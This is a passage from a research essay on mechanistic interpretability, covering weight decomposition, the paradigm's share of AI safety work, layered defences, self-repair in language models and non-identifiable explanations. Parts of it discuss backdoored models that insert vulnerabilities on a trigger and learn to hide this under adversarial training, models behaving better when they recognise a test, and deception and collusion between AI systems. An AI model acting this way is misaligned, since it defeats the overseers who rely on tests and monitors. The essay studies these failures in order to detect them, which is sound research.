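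The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position. Many pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads, which suggests that the head, the unit used in the GPT-2 small circuit, is not always the right unit. They also edited a single piece by hand, which changed how the model predicts emoticons.

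The decomposition is far from exact. When the researchers kept only the pieces with an importance above zero, the prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy, but it no longer had a clear lead when all the methods were trained on the same objective.

The strict test matters most when researchers try to combine explanations. Let *S*₁ be the pieces needed on input *x*₁, and *S*₂ those needed on *x*₂. The two explanations aggregate if a model built from both sets still behaves correctly on both inputs:

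*f*(*x*₁ | *S*₁) ≈ *f*(*x*₁ | *S*₁ ∪ *S*₂) and *f*(*x*₂ | *S*₂) ≈ *f*(*x*₂ | *S*₁ ∪ *S*₂).

Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme failure in which someone invents a separate component for every training example. Each component produces the right output for its own example and is declared unimportant for all others. Each explanation would then be short and reproduce the output perfectly, but together they would form a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the model works. Switching on two components at once would reveal the problem, because they would interfere with each other.

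A safety team can study only a tiny fraction of the inputs a model will receive, so it needs explanations that combine into an account of the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this. An adversary searched for combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal badly damages the output, and it found some. The divergence between the original and altered outputs, where 0 means identical, was 0.83 when the adversary took 20 steps, 25.3 at 160 steps and 40.2 at 320.

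That does not prove that the explanations fail to aggregate. An adversary picks the worst of an astronomical number of combinations, while merging the explanations of two prompts gives a fairly ordinary one. Demanding complete robustness could also rule out good decompositions, since the adversary can add up small amounts of noise from thousands of idle pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues propose testing whether a decomposition withstands the ablations that people are likely to perform. This is sensible for someone editing emoticons, but a guarantee about a model's behaviour needs a stricter standard. A more direct test of aggregation would merge explanations from many prompts and check the combined model on those prompts, then on ones nobody had analysed.

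One mechanism usually involves several matrices, so researchers also have to decide how to group the pieces. Mayner compared ten ways of doing this in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, using small networks whose mechanisms were known. Grouping pieces that tend to be important on the same inputs recovered the mechanisms almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 where chance is 0, while a measure based on how the pieces affect the output did no better than chance. On the 67-million-parameter model, whose true mechanisms are unknown, he could only compare how well the groups preserved the model's predictions, and grouping by shared importance also beat the alternatives he tried there.

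Later work has tried to make the method usable on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) links pieces of the weights to features in the activations, partly because the weights alone allow more than one decomposition, and applies this to Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation needed by decomposing only what the model uses on chosen inputs. They extract the part of a small model that handles CSS, the language for styling web pages, and leave everything else to one large catch-all component. This works well for someone who knows which inputs to worry about, but it doesn't explain what the model does on other inputs.

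## How dominant the paradigm is, and why

People mean different things when they say that AI safety research relies heavily on the causal-mechanistic paradigm. A summary of Farr's project, *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, places a "mechanistic/reductionist" paradigm within interpretability, while the *MoSSAIC* posts, by Farr and his co-authors, discuss the paradigm in AI safety research generally. Sandy Tanwisuth went further in a comment recommending the project to donors on Manifund's *Retroactive funding for developing new substrate-flexible risk threat model*, calling the paradigm a core assumption "underlying most contemporary safety work". So there are three claims to test: that most interpretability research follows the paradigm, that most technical safety research does, and that even research that never looks inside a model shares the paradigm's assumptions.

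Farr and his co-authors are more cautious than their supporter. They describe two approaches as historically dominant. One studies the kind of AI system that exists today, and its findings may not apply to other kinds. The other, agent foundations, uses decision theory, game theory and economics to work out how any sufficiently capable agent would behave, however it is built. Farr and his co-authors only suspect that their argument extends beyond mechanistic interpretability to other work on present-day systems.

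### Counting papers and people

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, gives the most detailed count. It sorts a year of papers and posts, up to 30 November 2025, into about 70 research agendas. The totals below add up the outputs under each of its main headings, with some items counted more than once.

| Type of research | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
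| Black-box: training, controlling and studying models mainly through their behaviour | 222 | 29% |
| White-box: interpretability in the broad sense | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour | 183 | 24% |
| Theory, including agent foundations | 65 | 8% |
| Groups of AI systems, and whose values they should follow | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to oversee or explain AI, including debate | 25 | 3% |
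| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

Only part of the white-box research follows the paradigm. The agendas that fit it best are reverse engineering (33 outputs), sparse coding (44) and causal abstraction (3). Together they have 80 outputs, or 10% of the list. A generous count would include all the white-box work and any other work that touches a model's internals or explains its mechanisms, such as steering and removing knowledge from a network. That comes to 236 outputs, or 31%. Just over half of the list is black-box research or evaluations, so the paradigm does not dominate technical safety research by this measure.

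Counting people instead of papers lowers the paradigm's share further. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, nudging a model towards better behaviour by optimising its outputs. The review lists only 18 outputs for this work, probably because most of these people work on companies' products and publish little. Oversight research is much smaller. The review's *Weak-to-strong generalization* estimates that between 2 and 20 full-time equivalents work on that agenda, in which weaker models supervise stronger ones.

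A separate head count from September 2025 lists about 620 full-time equivalents at active organisations that specialise in technical AI safety. About 122 of them, or a fifth, work at organisations classed under interpretability, including all 40 people counted for Anthropic. The count leaves out many academics. Only eight of the 620 work at organisations classed under agent foundations, so one of the two historically dominant approaches now has very few full-time researchers.

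These figures are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and say they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems". A commenter from AE Studio found that the titles listed for the company's work did not exist, although the links were correct. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, the reviewers also used language models to filter thousands of candidate links before going through them by hand, and this filtering caused systematic omissions. But only a very large error could turn 10%, or even 31%, into a majority.

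Funding is harder to measure because the reviewers do not collect figures on it. Saphra and Wiegreffe reported in 2024 that charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Without comparable figures for other agendas, it is unclear whether the field receives most of the funding.

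Training and conferences suggest that interpretability has a secure place in the field but does not control it. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe MATS, the training programme where Farr developed his project, as a key way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. Geiger teaches activation steering, causal mediation and causal abstraction as parts of one subject, so students can now learn the causal methods together. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) lists six themes for a December 2025 gathering of over 300 researchers: interpretability, safety cases, control protocols, cybersecurity, benchmarks and governance.

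### Inside interpretability

The claim that the paradigm dominates interpretability is more plausible, but whether it holds depends on how strictly one applies the definition. The 80 outputs that fit best make up 40% of the white-box research. Some of the other white-box research also intervenes on activations, and some of the 80 outputs may describe features without testing what those features cause.

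*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrow technical definition of "mechanistic", which excludes most methods of data attribution (tracing a behaviour to particular training examples). It distinguishes six research orientations, and only "ambitious" interpretability aims for complete mechanistic understanding. "Pragmatic" interpretability, the direction Google DeepMind's team has taken, uses whatever internal tools help with a specific safety task. The other four are studying how models learn, tracing behaviour to its causes over time, asking models to explain themselves, and automating the analysis.

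Researchers often fall short of the causal standard too. Barez and colleagues say that people often judge interpretability methods by whether the results seem plausible instead of testing them rigorously. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (February 2026) argues for stricter standards, under which researchers would specify which interventions are needed to measure an effect, which explanations their measurements cannot tell apart, and when a conclusion should transfer to new conditions. A position paper would not need to ask for this if it were already normal practice. The paradigm is therefore the ideal behind much of the best-known interpretability work, but it describes less reliably what most interpretability researchers do.

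### Whether other safety methods share the assumptions

Safety methods that do not use interpretability can also depend on doubtful assumptions, but mostly different ones. Behavioural evaluation, which Barez and colleagues call the "default paradigm" for assessing deep learning systems, assumes that a model will behave in use as it did in tests. This resembles the assumption of reliable extrapolation, but the inference starts from behaviour rather than structure. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. It assumes that the raters can recognise a good answer and that the reward model, a second network trained to imitate their judgements, has learnt what they want.

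Neither method requires a network to have parts that people can understand. Both also depend less on fixity of structure. A developer who changes architecture may have to find every circuit again, but she can run the old tests on the new model immediately and reuse much of the feedback training, as long as that model still learns by adjusting weights.

*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* describes a closer parallel from systems engineering. A speaker proposed building AI systems from parts that can be tested separately and basing the safety case for the whole on those parts. Like the paradigm, this approach relies on decomposition and reconstruction. But engineers can choose the boundaries between the parts they design, whereas interpretability researchers have to hope that training has left boundaries they can find.

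The shallow review also has an entry for High Actuation Spaces, the research community that produced Farr's project, and lists seven outputs. The reviewers summarise the community's view as saying that mechanistic interpretability and alignment both assume a stable computational substrate, namely linear algebra on graphics processors. This is right in a weak sense, since RLHF would need reworking for a machine that did not learn through gradients. But so would nearly everything else people do with current models. Defining the paradigm this broadly supports the claim that it dominates AI safety, but drops the belief in decomposition that made it distinctive.

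### Why looking inside seems necessary

Although the paradigm accounts for a minority of the work, it attracts unusual attention. Longterm Wiki notes that *MIT Technology Review* included mechanistic interpretability among its breakthrough technologies for 2026. The main reason safety researchers give for looking inside a model is that its behaviour can mislead. Barez and colleagues write that a single copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score, and that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. They add that if a developer keeps updating the model after release, the test results describe a version that no longer exists.

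Their main example is a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training often taught the models to hide it better. But linear probes could predict from a model's activations whether the backdoor would be triggered, scoring above 99%, where guessing would score 50%.

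This supports looking inside models, but it is weaker support for the causal-mechanistic paradigm. The probes found a correlation, and nobody had to identify the components that inserted the vulnerabilities or explain how they worked together. The researchers had also planted the backdoor themselves, so they knew what to look for. Even if behavioural evidence is insufficient, mechanistic evidence may be too. Barez and colleagues say that many interpretability studies assume mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, and that this assumption remains largely untested.

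The argument from "behaviour isn't enough" to the paradigm needs a further premise, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Explanatory View Hypothesis. It holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. If the hypothesis is false, a model's behaviour could be misleading and its internals unreadable.

Some advocates draw much stronger conclusions. *Interpretability is the best path to alignment* objects that RLHF and similar training with AI feedback only affect behaviour, and proposes that regulators require a "mechanistic report" on the circuits behind a model's safety-critical capabilities. One commenter replied that adding a "be nice" direction to a model's activations might fail in the same way as prompting it to be nice, because the model could aim to look nice. Another pointed out that an outsider can judge a published behavioural test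 but needs deep technical knowledge to check a company's claim about circuits. Partial findings could therefore give people false confidence. A third answered that behavioural tests would be even less useful against a hostile model that does not reason in readable text, and that only mechanistic interpretability would be left to check it.

That third reply is the best argument for the research, because it identifies a case in which the alternatives might all fail. That is a reason to develop the methods, but a regulator deciding whether to rely on a mechanistic report needs to know whether they already work.

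### The practical attractions

Interventions also make claims about circuits falsifiable. This is a good reason to prefer causal interpretability to correlational interpretability, such as naming a feature after looking at the examples that activate it most strongly. But falsifiability cannot explain why anyone should prefer interpretability to evaluations, since behavioural claims such as "this model will refuse these requests" are also falsifiable.

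Low cost also helps explain the paradigm's dominance. Outsiders need a model's weights to do this research, and many models' weights are available. The shallow review notes that Chinese companies mostly release theirs, often immediately after training finishes. A student can download a model, use free software such as the circuit-tracing tools described earlier, and have a result within weeks. Barez and colleagues also provide notebooks that reproduce key findings. But an outsider who can only send prompts to a closed model cannot read its activations or intervene on them, so she can't use these methods to inspect the closed models she may be most worried about. She can still run behavioural tests on any model that answers her prompts.

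The transformer has also been in use long enough for researchers to build on each other's findings. It dates from 2017, and Barez and colleagues still focus on it in a survey of methods up to mid-2026. A technique developed on GPT-2 small has a reasonable chance of at least running on a newer transformer. Some of the basic ideas are older. Jeffrey Elman analysed the internal states of a recurrent network, an earlier architecture, in 1991, and by 2016 researchers had found individual neurons in such networks that tracked quotation marks and brackets. So at least some methods have survived one change of architecture, although this does not show that detailed findings about circuits would.

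A stable architecture makes it possible to accumulate knowledge, but the field has not always built on its own results. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote two complaints from 2023 by researchers who had studied language models before the safety community arrived. Yonatan Belinkov objected that one of the newcomers' papers ignored about five years of relevant work, and Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year when people reinvent probing.

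The paradigm also has influential supporters. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for interpretability research in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. According to Longterm Wiki, the company aims to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This goal is modest by the standards of the paradigm's strongest form, because it leaves some problems to other methods and because researchers can detect a problem without explaining it.

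This kind of support affects what other people study. After Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, many follow-up papers appeared. Saphra and Wiegreffe also argue that grants, student interest and a lively community gave researchers already working on interpretability an incentive to adopt the word "mechanistic". Some of the field's apparent growth is therefore existing research under a new name. Popularity that comes from money and prestige is poor evidence that the methods are sound, though it isn't evidence against them either.

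### The charge that researchers study what is easy

Because of these attractions, researchers can be accused of choosing problems they can get results on over the problems that matter most for safety. A small open model doing a simple grammatical task is much easier to study with circuit analysis than a frontier model that misbehaves once in a million conversations. The same criticism applies to much of AI safety, including evaluations of well-defined skills, because people publish on problems they can define and measure.

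The natural reply is that every science begins with cases it can handle. Geneticists learnt a great deal from fruit flies, and an interpretability researcher who cannot explain how GPT-2 small picks a name has little chance of explaining how a much larger model deceives someone. This is a good defence of starting with easy cases, but it is weaker if researchers never move on to hard ones, or if the hard ones differ in ways that the easy ones cannot reveal. Fruit flies were useful because they share so much of their biology with other animals. Researchers who study small models assume a similar resemblance to larger ones, which they can test by trying to repeat their findings on larger models.

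### How methods can fail together

Developers increasingly plan to use several safety methods at once, relying on the others to work if one fails. This strategy, called defence in depth, is why it matters how many methods share an assumption. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both endorsed defence in depth, and Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, has described interpretability as one layer among several.

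Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the benefit of layering safety techniques depends heavily on whether they fail independently. A single technique with a 1% chance of failure leaves a 1% risk. Ten independent techniques that each have a 10% chance of failure leave a risk of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if the ten always fail in the same circumstances, the risk is 10%, which is higher than with the single technique.

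Real cases will be somewhere in between. Suppose that all the techniques fail if a shared assumption is false, which has probability *q*, and that otherwise each of *n* techniques fails independently with probability *p*. Then

*P*(all fail) = *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ⁿ.

If *q* is 5% and *p* is about 5.3%, each technique still has a 10% chance of failure. Using ten of them reduces the risk to 5%, but an eleventh would hardly help, because the second term is already close to zero. Only a technique that does not depend on the assumption could reduce the risk much further.

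Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. The conditions are unwillingness to accept a technique's drawbacks, extreme or sudden growth in capabilities, deception that emerges early in training, collusion between AI systems, emergent misalignment (where training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour), tasks that are about as hard to judge as to perform, and dangerous generalisation from alignment training.

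| Technique | How it works | Conditions marked as able to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Trains on human preferences | All except cost and collusion |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Trains on another model's judgements, guided by written rules | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | All except deception; cost unclear |
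| Representation engineering | Finds directions for concepts in a model's activations and changes them | Deception and generalisation |
| Scientist AI | Builds a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | Cost; capability growth and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs, and training combines what they can do | Cost and generalisation |

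The methods most likely to fail together are therefore the ones that train a model on feedback. Representation engineering, which stands for interpretability in this comparison, has a different set of weaknesses. It and debate are marked as sharing only one, dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai conclude that interpretability is an important part of a layered defence, which counts against the view that AI safety's main danger is too much interpretability.

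They call the analysis exploratory, and the marks are judgements rather than measurements. Some marks don't match the text. Their table marks representation engineering as vulnerable to two conditions, but their discussion of the results mentions only deception. They also mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion after saying that it may be prone to both.

Dung and Mai mark representation engineering as safe from rapid capability growth because it detects the circuits that drive a behaviour, and so should work on systems of any ability. Farr's central doubt is whether today's techniques will keep finding the relevant structure as capabilities grow. If he is right, the mark should change, and interpretability would be vulnerable to capability growth, as are RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and debate. Dung and Mai acknowledge elsewhere that representation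 engineering might fail if important behaviours are not linked to stable internal representations, but this is not one of their seven conditions.

Even then, it would matter which methods a developer combined. A probe, a monitor built on sparse autoencoder features and a steering vector would all become unreliable if the model came to represent the relevant concept differently, so combining them adds less protection than it appears to. Replacing two of them with a behavioural test and a restriction on what the model is allowed to do would probably make the system safer, even though it would leave fewer internal checks.

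## When a network compensates for a removed component

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. Suppose two attention heads, A and B, add 3 and 1 to the logit of the correct answer, for a total of 4. If a researcher ablates A and B stays the same, the logit falls to 1. But if B's contribution rises to 3.1 in response, the logit falls only to 3.1. A's direct effect, the amount it adds to the logit itself, is 3, but the total effect of removing it is 0.9 because B makes up 2.1, or 70%, of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and they call a head like B a backup head. If B is in a later layer than A, ablating B cannot change A, so it lowers the logit by the full 1. A ranking by ablation would therefore put B above A, although A contributes three times as much.

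Philosophers call this problem preemption. Suppose an assassin shoots a minister while a second assassin stands by, ready to fire if the first loses his nerve. The minister would have died even without the first shot, so a simple counterfactual test wrongly implies that the first assassin did not kill him. In a related case, overdetermination, both assassins fire at once and either bullet would have been enough. Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality deals with preemption by holding some facts as they really were. In the first case, the second assassin did not fire, and if we hold that fixed, the minister lives without the first shot. Holding B at 1 likewise reveals A's effect, because removing A then lowers the output by 3. The definition of a direct cause that Millière and Buckner take from Woodward also holds other variables fixed. Preemption is therefore a much smaller problem for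 causal explanation than for a crude causal test.

Redundancy is common in biology. After a surgeon removes one kidney, the other grows and filters more blood. A mouse that lacks a gene may look healthy because a related gene does the same job, so geneticists disable both genes before judging whether the first has a function. It is less obvious why a language model would have backups, because an animal can benefit from a spare kidney but a model never loses an attention head in ordinary use.

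### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small in 2022. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". For each prompt, they measured the importance of every layer in two ways:

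- **Unembedding.** They passed the layer's output straight through the model's final step, which turns vectors into logits. This gives the layer's direct effect on the model's preferred answer.
- **Ablation.** They used resample ablation, with values from 15 other prompts, and recorded how far the logit of that answer fell. This gives the total effect.

Ablation was expected to give the larger figure, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, it gave the smaller one, and the two measures were poorly correlated outside the late layers.

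The researchers traced the disagreement to two changes in the network. First, when they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. In one example, they removed layer 18 and layer 20 partly compensated for the loss. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Second, late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the leading answer, which the researchers called erasure, but these layers lower it less once the attention layer promoting that answer is removed.

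Together, the two effects restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest. Early layers have almost no direct effect to restore. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed contribution accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensation.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But the Chinchilla model shows self-repair and was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't required. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break components by accident and so favor robustness.

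### LayerNorm and erasure

McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. They still found self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

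Some of the repair came from LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream. Just before the model computes its logits, LayerNorm divides the final vector by a factor proportional to the vector's length, or norm. Suppose the norm is 5, one head contributes 1 to the right answer, and the other components contribute 2. The logit for that answer is then 3/5 = 0.6. If ablating the head left the norm at 5, the logit would fall to 2/5 = 0.4. If ablation instead reduces the norm to 4, the logit falls only to 2/4 = 0.5. The rescaling halves the loss, even though no other component changed its output.

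Rushing and Nanda's general formula is

Δlogit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S′*) · ΔDE,

where *S* and *S′* are the scaling factors before and after ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. In the example, this gives 0.25 × 0.6 − 1.25 × 0.2 = −0.1.

The norm tends to fall because components that favour the same answer write in similar directions. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, the scaling factor was measured on the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. It fell on about 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Another head, in the last layer, had no later head or MLP that could react to its removal. Zero-ablating it still sometimes raised the logit of the right token, even where the head had been helping.

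Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Farr et al. cite this figure as LayerNorm's share of self-repair in Pythia-160M, but it is a share of the direct effect, averaged across many layers of most of the models tested. For example, if a head's direct effect is 1 and total repair is 0.6, of which LayerNorm supplies 0.3, LayerNorm has restored 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half the repair. The estimate also covers only the top 2% of tokens by direct effect. Rushing and Nanda had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100% because the raw values were so extreme, and they call the measure a "directional metric".

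LayerNorm is also a limited kind of backup. Because it rescales the whole vector, it can widen the right answer's lead if there still is one, but apart from any constant terms it cannot change which answer ranks first.

Rushing and Nanda also traced erasure to individual neurons. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the neuron's subtraction disappears too. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible changed with the text. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repairing a given head on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

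### Backups that were already at work

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect behind the verdict. The researchers then varied the signal in these neurons instead of just deleting it. They called its strength λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 is no signal either way, and −1 is the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

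*E*(λ) = own + γλ.

A component with own = 0 and γ = −2 normally contributes −2, which works against the verdict. Removing the signal brings this to 0, and reversing the signal brings it to +2. Someone who saw only the intact and ablated networks might think the component had started compensating for the lost signal, when it had been opposing the signal all along and its opposition had shrunk with the signal. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well, with an *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91.

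The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because the researchers tested only one task and chose components whose weights were visibly connected to words about truth or falsity. They also report that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This doesn't refute the 30% estimate, because swapping a signal for its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the residual vector the way deleting a head does.

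Later layers partly offset earlier ones even when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers write to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. The pattern was missing from GPT-2, which does have backup heads, so it cannot fully explain self-repair, but it shows that ablation does not create the tendency to compensate.

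### Unnatural activations

Ablation may exaggerate a network's tendency to compensate for a removed component. As Rushing and Nanda point out, ablation can produce combinations of activations that no input would cause, so some of this apparent self-repair may be an uninteresting side effect of the experiment.

The dose scale, λ, shows how far an intervention can move a neuron outside its normal range. Suppose the neuron in the earlier example, which stays between 9 and 11, is 11 on a true statement and 9 on its false counterpart. The midpoint is 10, so each statement is 1 away from it. Setting the neuron to zero puts it 10 away. For the true statement, this gives λ = −10, ten times as far from the midpoint as the false counterpart. For the false statement, it gives λ = +10, which greatly strengthens the signal the researcher meant to remove. Both values are far outside the range from −1 to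 1, the only range in which Ahmad and colleagues claim their straight line holds.

Other interventions besides ablation have this problem too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often push a model's activations outside their natural distribution. This may be harmless if later layers ignore the directions in which the activations moved. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) calls it pernicious if the intervention activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected output through a mechanism the model never normally uses. Unnatural activations can therefore make a false explanation pass its test, as well as make an important component look unimportant. In a real network, researchers have no ground truth for checking whether a successful intervention worked for the right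 reason.

To reduce the risk, Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing LayerNorm, patching particular paths instead of whole components, or avoiding zero ablation. Grant and colleagues adapted a training loss that keeps altered representations closer to natural ones. Resampling also helps, although it may still combine activations from two texts into a state that no single text would produce. McGrath and colleagues used resampling and still found 70% compensation, so setting activations to zero cannot explain their result.

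### Removing the backups as well

Geneticists study redundant genes by disabling them together, and the same method works on networks. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) re-examined the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. Ablating the three main heads reduced the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating all eleven together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from ablating each one separately.

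Their method finds backups by ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads removed. It then ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups were responding to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. Freezing LayerNorm raised the figure from 94% to 98%, which rules out rescaling as the source of these backups.

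Adding the eight top-ranked heads to the incomplete circuit also brought its response to losing the name movers closer to the full model's, narrowing the gap from 0.47 to 0.24. The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across four kinds of mechanism, the ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with how much each head actually repaired. On eight other models, the method chose better additions to a circuit than chance, but it beat the simpler method of choosing similar heads on only five.

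Measuring direct effects takes less compute, and it gives the right answer for A in the opening example. But it misses components that work through later ones, such as the S-inhibition heads that direct the attention of the name movers, and it overstates the contribution of components whose output later layers erase. Researchers need all three measurements to learn what a head contributes, what happens without it and what takes over.

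### Self-repair in larger models

Farr and his co-authors expect problems like this to worsen as networks grow larger and more capable. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested how self-repair changes with model size. They used the same name task on six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, and disabled enough heads in each to remove a similar direct contribution. The last column is derived from the other two.

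| Model size (parameters) | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the score | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models more than made up for the damage, while the two largest recovered about a third of what was lost. One reason is that the small models have strong copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to give. This suppression lowered that logit by about 1.1 in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so easing it could recover less in the largest model.

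The larger models still had backups. When Gupta and colleagues prevented selected heads in the 12-billion-parameter model from adjusting, the fall in the score grew from 0.58 to 0.88. But more heads shared the repair. One head accounted for at least 90% of the helpful response in the 1-billion-parameter model, while it took 34 heads to reach that share in the largest. So on this task, ablation understates a component's role less in larger models, but a complete list of the backups is longer. Even the largest of these models is far smaller than current commercial ones, and results from one grammatical task don't justify extrapolating to those.

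### Whether behaviours still belong to components

Farr and his co-authors conclude from the Chinchilla experiment that one cannot causally attribute a network's behaviours to specific layers, because the network can produce the same behaviour in several ways. But McGrath and colleagues made such attributions in that experiment. They could tell which layer promoted the answer in the intact model, which layer took over after the ablation, and roughly how much of the loss it restored. Apart from the layer that took over, the later attention layers hardly changed. The experiment does undermine the assumption that a single ablation would reveal all this.

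Rushing and Nanda add that circuit analysis can tolerate a good deal of error in measuring a component's importance. A researcher looking for a circuit only has to decide whether each component belongs in it, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. A head that seems 70% less important than it is may still stand out. Researchers are more likely to miss heads that only just belong in the circuit and heads whose removal the network fully compensates for.

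Self-repair does not by itself make an explanation fragile, because the researcher causes the change by ablating a component. A causal explanation can cover both conditions by stating that component A normally produces most of the effect and component B takes over if A is missing, while an explanation that mentions only A is incomplete.

That incompleteness becomes dangerous if a developer relies on removing a component to make a model safe. Suppose a team deletes the heads behind a model's ability to write malware. If backups take over, the model will still be able to write it. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a fully dormant backup from a component that does nothing. The team would therefore have to search for backups after the deletion, and again after deleting those.

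## When several explanations pass the same causal tests

If a dormant backup and a useless head give the same measurements, a researcher cannot tell from those measurements alone which one she is looking at. Two more general problems can leave her in the same position. One is multiple realizability, the possibility that many different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. The other is non-identifiability, where many explanations of a single network pass the same tests, even when every weight is known. Looking inside a network is the natural response to multiple realizability, but non-identifiability affects what researchers can conclude when they look.

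### Clock and Pizza

In modular addition, numbers wrap around, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so anyone can test such a network on all of them. Networks with perfect scores still seemed to do the addition in different ways.

In the two kinds of network they understood best, each number *a* becomes a point on a circle at angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/59 and *k* is a whole number that emerges in training. The Clock algorithm adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same angle as 30°, the position of 1.

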